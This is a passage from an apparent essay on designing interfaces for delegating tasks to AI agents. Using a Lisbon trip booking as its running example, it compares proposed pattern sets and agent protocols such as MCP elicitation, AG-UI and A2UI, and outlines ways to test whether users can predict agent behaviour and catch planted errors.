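The same seven terms would work for other jobs because, unlike the plays in Playbook, they describe the handover rather than the task. If the user asked an agent to find a plumber, the limit might be that the visit must be in the evening, and the authority might be to agree to a call-out fee of up to €100. Someone who had learned to read the Lisbon request could read this one too.

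### Fixed meanings and familiar words

Familiar words can mislead people about how a system behaves, as Claude's "Needs approval" setting and the Dutch naval label "human-approved" both did. A useful definition would specify the behaviour in advance. "Ask first" could guarantee that nothing happens until the user answers, that silence never counts as a yes, and that a yes covers only the action on the screen, even if the next one is similar.

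People also need to see the words to learn them. Cut and Paste were in a menu at the top of the screen, but many of the instructions people give agents are stored in files. According to Nielsen Norman Group's *Context Libraries*, even people who use Claude heavily rarely edit these files and often can't find them. Shneiderman (2026) similarly complains in *155th NOTE on Human-Centered AI* that most users don't know about ChatGPT's 25 built-in writing styles.

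Plain labels such as "Up to €150" and "Ask first" are probably easier to learn than the names designers use among themselves. They also have to work in translation, because a vocabulary that only worked in English would leave out most of the people who might use it. UX Magazine's *agentic ux when the interface stops waiting for you* points out that global frameworks for agents haven't yet adequately addressed India's many languages or its users' varying experience with computers.

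### Enforcement

A program can hold an agent to a limit only if the program can read the relevant facts. If the airline sends its fare as a number, the program can compare the fare with €150 and block the payment. An agent that clicks through the airline's website is harder to restrain, since the program may receive only a click on a button marked "Continue". In that case the bank could enforce the limit by issuing a temporary card number with €150 on it.

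Other lines, such as the goal, will always depend on the model, so enforcement can't guarantee a good result. It can still limit how bad the result is, as the $9 minimum did for sellers on Kasbah. A product could mark the lines that code enforces, perhaps with a small lock, so that users know which ones depend on the model's judgement.

### Pattern sets that designers have proposed

Designers have already proposed many of these ideas. One of the most detailed sets comes from Victor Yocco, a researcher at the software company ServiceNow, whose *Designing For Agentic AI* (*Smashing Magazine*, February 2026) describes six patterns. An Intent Preview shows the agent's plan, and an Autonomy Dial sets how independently the agent works on each kind of task. An Explainable Rationale gives the reason for an action, and a Confidence Signal shows how sure the agent is. An Action Audit lists what the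 agent has done, with an undo button for each action where possible. An Escalation Pathway lets the agent ask for help.

Yocco's main example is similar to the Lisbon trip. An airline has cancelled a flight, and the agent proposes to cancel the old booking, take a non-stop flight at 2:30 p.m., tell the hotel about the late arrival and email the new itinerary to the user and an assistant. The user can accept the plan, edit it or take over. The plan is easy to read, but it doesn't show the new fare or which steps the user could reverse. Yocco recommends showing how long the user can undo an action, but only in the separate pattern for after the agent has acted.

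Other proposals are broader. AI Guild Blue's *Stop Designing the Chat Box* (2026) reports that the usability specialist Jakob Nielsen distinguished three styles of AI interaction in October 2026. In turn-taking, the user and the computer wait for each other. Task agents work independently and return when they have finished, and always-on agents don't wait for the user at all. These categories help designers recognise what they are building, but they don't give users a way to set a limit. AI Guild Blue adds some of the missing parts, including a "brief" at the start of a task and a "hand-back" that shows what the agent changed, what it skipped and what still needs a decision.

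The designer Marie-Claire Dean uses the term "Delegative UX" (user experience). *Delegative UX* (Sari, 2026) defines it as what lets people "see, track and understand work being done in their name". This definition covers evidence better than authority. Dean's *Your UX Skills Were Built for One Kind of Intelligence* goes further by offering phrases a user might say to an agent, such as "Optimise for X", "Avoid Y" and "Notify me only if…". The first two are examples of what Miller called a policy and a negative constraint in 2005.

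The essay on Huxiu has the fullest list of terms. It proposes that interfaces manage goals, responsibilities, the shared state of the work, triggers, authority, exceptions, verification and recovery. In its example, a business traveller tells an agent to follow past preferences but to ask about anything over 3,000 yuan, the risk of having to rebook, overnight flights or visa problems. The instruction combines a goal, a spending limit and several other conditions for asking, and most people could understand it without training.

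Large companies have mostly published principles. Microsoft's 18 *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (2019) include making it easy to correct the system and having it ask or do less when it is unsure what the user wants. Microsoft wrote them for products such as recommenders and voice assistants, before general agents existed. For *Working towards higher-quality agentic experiences* (2026), Automattic, which runs WordPress.com, drew up thirteen practices from Microsoft's and Google's guidance and a review of its own products. The principle "Give users control" still left the designers to decide when to ask permission, what needed a preview and how a user would recover from a mistake.

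| Candidate | Terms it covers | Fixed meaning across products | Words for users | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yocco's six patterns | Goal, authority, question, evidence, recovery | Partly, through detailed examples | Yes, on the buttons | Left to engineers |
| Nielsen's three styles | Part of trigger | Yes, for the styles themselves | No, the names are for designers | None |
| Dean's Delegative UX | Evidence, with goal, limits and question in examples | No | Yes, in sample phrases | None |
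| Huxiu's eight objects | All seven, with limits as part of the goal | No | Partly, in examples | Partly, through separate permission rules |
| Microsoft's 18 guidelines | Question and recovery, with parts of authority and trigger | No, each team interprets them | No, they address designers | None |

None of the candidates meets all the requirements, but the articles were written for other purposes. Most of the gaps are in the same two columns. Writers have been good at finding the ideas, but an article can't make competing companies use a word the same way or write the code that enforces it.

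### The same ideas under different names

Comparing four of the sets side by side shows the overlap more clearly. The four include Nielsen's earlier proposals, from *Slow AI* (2025), for agents that run for hours or days.

| Idea | Yocco | Nielsen | AI Guild Blue | Huxiu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing the task and its bounds | Intent Preview, Autonomy Dial | Run contract | Brief | Goal, Authority |
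| Bringing a decision to the user | Escalation Pathway | Upfront clarification | Interruption threshold | Exception |
| Showing what happened | Action Audit | Conceptual breadcrumbs | Hand-back | Verification |
| Reversing or resuming work | Undo | Checkpoints | – | Recovery |
| Starting without a request | – | – | – | Trigger |

Three ideas appear in all four sets and recovery appears in three, but no two sets share a name for any of them. Only the Huxiu essay has a separate term for what starts the work, although always-on agents depend on such a trigger. Matching the names takes some judgement because a breadcrumb showing an agent's reasoning isn't quite the same as proof of a finished booking.

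The names for the whole subject vary too. According to Shaped by AI's *AI-Agent mediated navigation*, Nielsen predicted a move to "Delegative UI" in 2026, months before Dean's essay on Delegative UX. In 2021, van Berkel and colleagues sorted interaction with AI into intermittent, continuous and proactive kinds. In the intermittent kind, a person starts and the system responds almost at once, which is close to what Nielsen now calls turn-taking.

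This agreement is encouraging, but it doesn't meet the rule that a pattern needs three independent uses. These writers probably read one another, and AI Guild Blue openly builds on Nielsen. Several articles recommending a hand-back screen are also weaker evidence than three competing products that include one.

Some collections contain ideas that the seven terms leave out. Pattern Playground, an online library that draws on Christopher Noessel's 2017 book *Designing Agentive Technology*, includes a check-in where the agent asks whether a long-running task is still worth doing. It also covers rehearsal, which keeps people skilled enough to take over from the agent, and what happens to an agent's work when its user can no longer end it. A traveller could ignore most of these ideas when using an agent for one trip, but they become necessary when an agent has paid a household's bills for ten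 years.

### What technical protocols add

Protocols, agreed formats that let programs from different companies exchange messages, can provide some of what the articles can't. Three of them cover communication between an agent and its user.

Since June 2025, the Model Context Protocol has included elicitation, a feature that lets an outside service the agent is using ask the user a structured question. The service sends a short list of fields, each for text, a number, a yes or no, or a choice from a list, and the user's application turns them into a form. A hotel's service could offer three nights, four nights split between two hotels, or no change. The application then reports whether the user answered, declined, or closed the form without choosing.

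The protocol usefully separates a refusal from a missing answer, but it doesn't determine what the agent does next. When the user closes the form, one product could leave the bookings alone and another could ask again every ten minutes. Elicitation covers questions from services, but when the agent itself is unsure whether to shorten the stay, its developers choose how it asks.

The same protocol lets a service label its tools, for example as read-only or destructive. An application could use the labels to decide when to ask the user. The protocol's designers treat them only as hints, because the service supplies its own labels, which may be wrong or deliberately misleading.

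AG-UI, which CopilotKit introduced in 2025, standardises the stream of events between a running agent and an application. It defines messages for the start and end of a run, each use of a tool and changes in the agent's state. An application that handles these events can show a status such as "checking the hotel" for any agent that sends them. According to the essay on Huxiu, AG-UI is important because the agent's state, its tool use and the user's actions all pass through one live connection.

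A2UI, which Google released at the end of 2025, lets an agent send a description of a form or card as data. The application builds the form or card from components its developers have approved, so the agent never sends code for the user's device to run. The Lisbon agent could present three hotel options as cards that match the rest of the application.

These formats do some of what the Macintosh Toolbox did, but Apple's code came with rules about what each menu command should mean. A message can be valid under a protocol even if its card reads "Same hotel, confirmed" and doesn't mention the missing night. Designers still have to decide when the agent should ask the user, what an approval covers and whether the evidence comes from the hotel or from the model.

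A2UI could make behaviour less consistent if agents composed a different screen for each request. While a changing layout is fine for comparing hotels, users approving a payment would be better served by a fixed form that the agent can fill in but not rearrange.

### Would better models make this unnecessary?

Some people expect interfaces to matter less as AI improves. *Evolution of interaction-free usage in the wake of AI* predicts that the main mode of human-computer interaction will be ["no HCI"], meaning long phases in which people use software without interacting with it.

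Nielsen (2025) similarly suggested in *No More User Interface?* that AI might end traditional interface design. Claude Code's auto mode gives this view some support, because it has already replaced most of the approval prompts its users once answered.

Better models will probably remove more of these steps. In the Huxiu essay, how much interface a task needs depends on its risk, reversibility, uncertainty and duration, so a short, safe task that the user can easily reverse may need hardly any. *Evolution of interaction-free usage in the wake of AI* foresees "no HCI", which could turn out to be right for tasks such as filing receipts.

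An agent's competence doesn't determine what it is allowed to do, and even a better model won't have access to preferences its user has never expressed. *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier* argues that organisations can't safely infer an agent's authority from its apparent competence, because an agent may be good at one step of a job and bad at the next.

That argument would weaken if models became equally good at everything, but the garage example would still apply. Drivers want an estimate even from an excellent mechanic, because the money is theirs and they may prefer to sell the car. More capable agents will also get larger jobs, so their users will have more to lose from a misunderstanding.

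### The risk of settling too early

A standard can preserve a bad idea. Nielsen, writing in *UX Roundup* (2026) about thirty years of design guidelines, remarks that each list preserves the worries the field had when the list was settled. A list from early 2025 might have required approval for every command, and people would now be clicking through prompts to comply. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) calls for resisting convergence on the chatbot and for more work on systems that don't rely on conversation.

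Conventions are easier to change before many people have learned them. Between 1980 and 1984, Apple changed the X key from pasting text to cutting it. Few people had learned the old keys, so the change did little harm. The same change today would cause millions of people to cut text when they meant to paste.

But products copy one another even without a standard, so declining to set one doesn't keep the options open. *Terminal Is All You Need* (De Masi, 2026) describes how coding agents have converged on the terminal, a text-only window. The programmer types a request, the agent shows a proposed change, the programmer approves it and the agent runs the tests. De Masi argues that this convergence reflects real advantages. Even so, this way of working suits people who can read code, and approval prompts spread with it although most users rarely refuse one.

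A reasonable compromise is to standardize what terms mean but not how interfaces look. Companies could agree now that a spending limit covers the whole task, including fees, and that withdrawing a permission stops all further actions. Neither rule depends on how good the model is. It is too early to standardize displays for following an agent's work, because researchers are still finding out which ones help people notice mistakes.

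### Tools instead of agents

Shneiderman still objects to the idea of an agent, for much the same reasons as in 1997. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) quotes his plea to stop portraying AI as "intelligent autonomous teammates" and describe it as a powerful tool.

In *Control panels to clarify user intent with Large Language Models* (2026), Shneiderman instead proposes a control panel. Users start with a request in ordinary language and refine it with buttons, menus, check boxes and sliders. The panel shows people options they wouldn't have thought to type, and AI can set the defaults. In a keynote that March, he used airline and hotel booking pages as examples.

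Shneiderman put the argument to Chirag Shah, who studies how people look for information. Shah agreed that AI is a tool but thought the description understated the stakes, because a hammer doesn't change what its users believe they know. Ryen White, who has written in favour of search agents, raised the question of how to control long-running tasks and coordinate several agents.

White's point shows the limit of the control panel that Shneiderman has described. Shneiderman's proposed panel for ChatGPT sets the goal, style, tone and format of an answer that the user will read. It doesn't cover what an agent should do if it finds the hotel full while its user is asleep. For that, the panel would need lines for authority, questions and recovery, which would make it look much like the Lisbon table.

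The disagreement may therefore be smaller than it sounds. In slides from a 2021 talk, Shneiderman treats human control and automation as separate scales, so a design can be high on both. He calls such designs "supertools" and includes digital cameras among his examples. A vocabulary for delegation doesn't require anyone to think of software as a colleague, since "up to €150, until Friday" would work equally well as a setting on a machine.

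The main advantage of typing a request is that users can ask for things a panel doesn't list. *Beyond the Chatbot*, a post on Google's developer forum, treats chat and graphical controls as points on a spectrum that designers can combine. The Lisbon user could type the goal, where free language is most useful, and set the budget and deadline with controls.

### Testing a vocabulary

Engineers could run the first tests without users. They could build a fake airline and a fake hotel with no room on the last night, then give the Lisbon request to agents from several companies. Each agent should stop and ask before accepting three nights. The engineers could then raise the cost of the flight change to €160, or leave the agent's question unanswered until after the deadline. If products responded differently to "ask first", they wouldn't share a vocabulary, even if their screens looked similar.

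Tests with people should begin by measuring how well they can predict what the agent will do. Participants would read a request and a situation, such as a full hotel, and say whether the agent will go ahead, ask or stop. Participants who guessed would be right about a third of the time. Researchers would compare people who saw the seven terms with people who saw the same instructions as a paragraph. Yocco suggests hiding a plan and asking people ten seconds later to list its steps. This is a good check on whether they read the plan, but they can remember every step and still not know what the agent will do when one fails.

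To find out whether people catch errors, researchers would plant some. Half of the finished trips might contain a fault, such as a missing night or a message to the client. The correct trips matter as much as the faulty ones, because a participant who rejected everything would catch every fault. A standard measure from psychology takes both into account:

d′ = z(share of faulty results rejected) − z(share of correct results rejected)

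Here z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a normal curve. Someone who rejects 80% of the faulty trips and 20% of the correct ones scores about 1.7. Someone who rejects 90% of the faulty trips but also 80% of the correct ones scores only about 0.4, despite catching more faults. Faults should be rare in at least one version of the test, since people grow careless with agents that are usually right.

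Measures that companies can collect easily may be misleading. Yocco suggests that users should accept more than 85% of plans without editing them. By that standard, Claude Code's plans would fail and its approval prompts would easily pass, even though testers let dangerous commands through at those prompts. Yocco also recommends checking that users accept plans more often when the agent is more confident, but an agent that was persuasive and confidently wrong would score well on that check.

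Automattic's trial shows how far designers are from tests of this kind. The company sensibly set its criteria beforehand, and two designers then used its guidance on their own projects. Both reported that it had influenced real decisions. Their reports are useful evidence that designers can apply the practices, but the trial did not test whether people using the finished products would notice a mistake.

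The most demanding test is whether the skill carries over to a second product, since that is what makes a pattern a convention. One group would practise with an agent that uses the seven terms, then switch to another company's agent that also uses them. A second group, of complete beginners, would start with the new agent. Practice with any agent would probably help a little, so a third group would practise for as long as the first, but with an agent that uses different words, before switching. Suppose the first job with the new agent takes the first group six minutes, the beginners ten and the third group nine. The shared terms would then account for three of the four minutes saved.

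The researchers should also include a product that uses a familiar word in an unfamiliar way. For example, a user who has learned that silence means no might switch to an agent that treats ten minutes of silence as a yes. Users who had learned the vocabulary well would be less likely to check for the difference.
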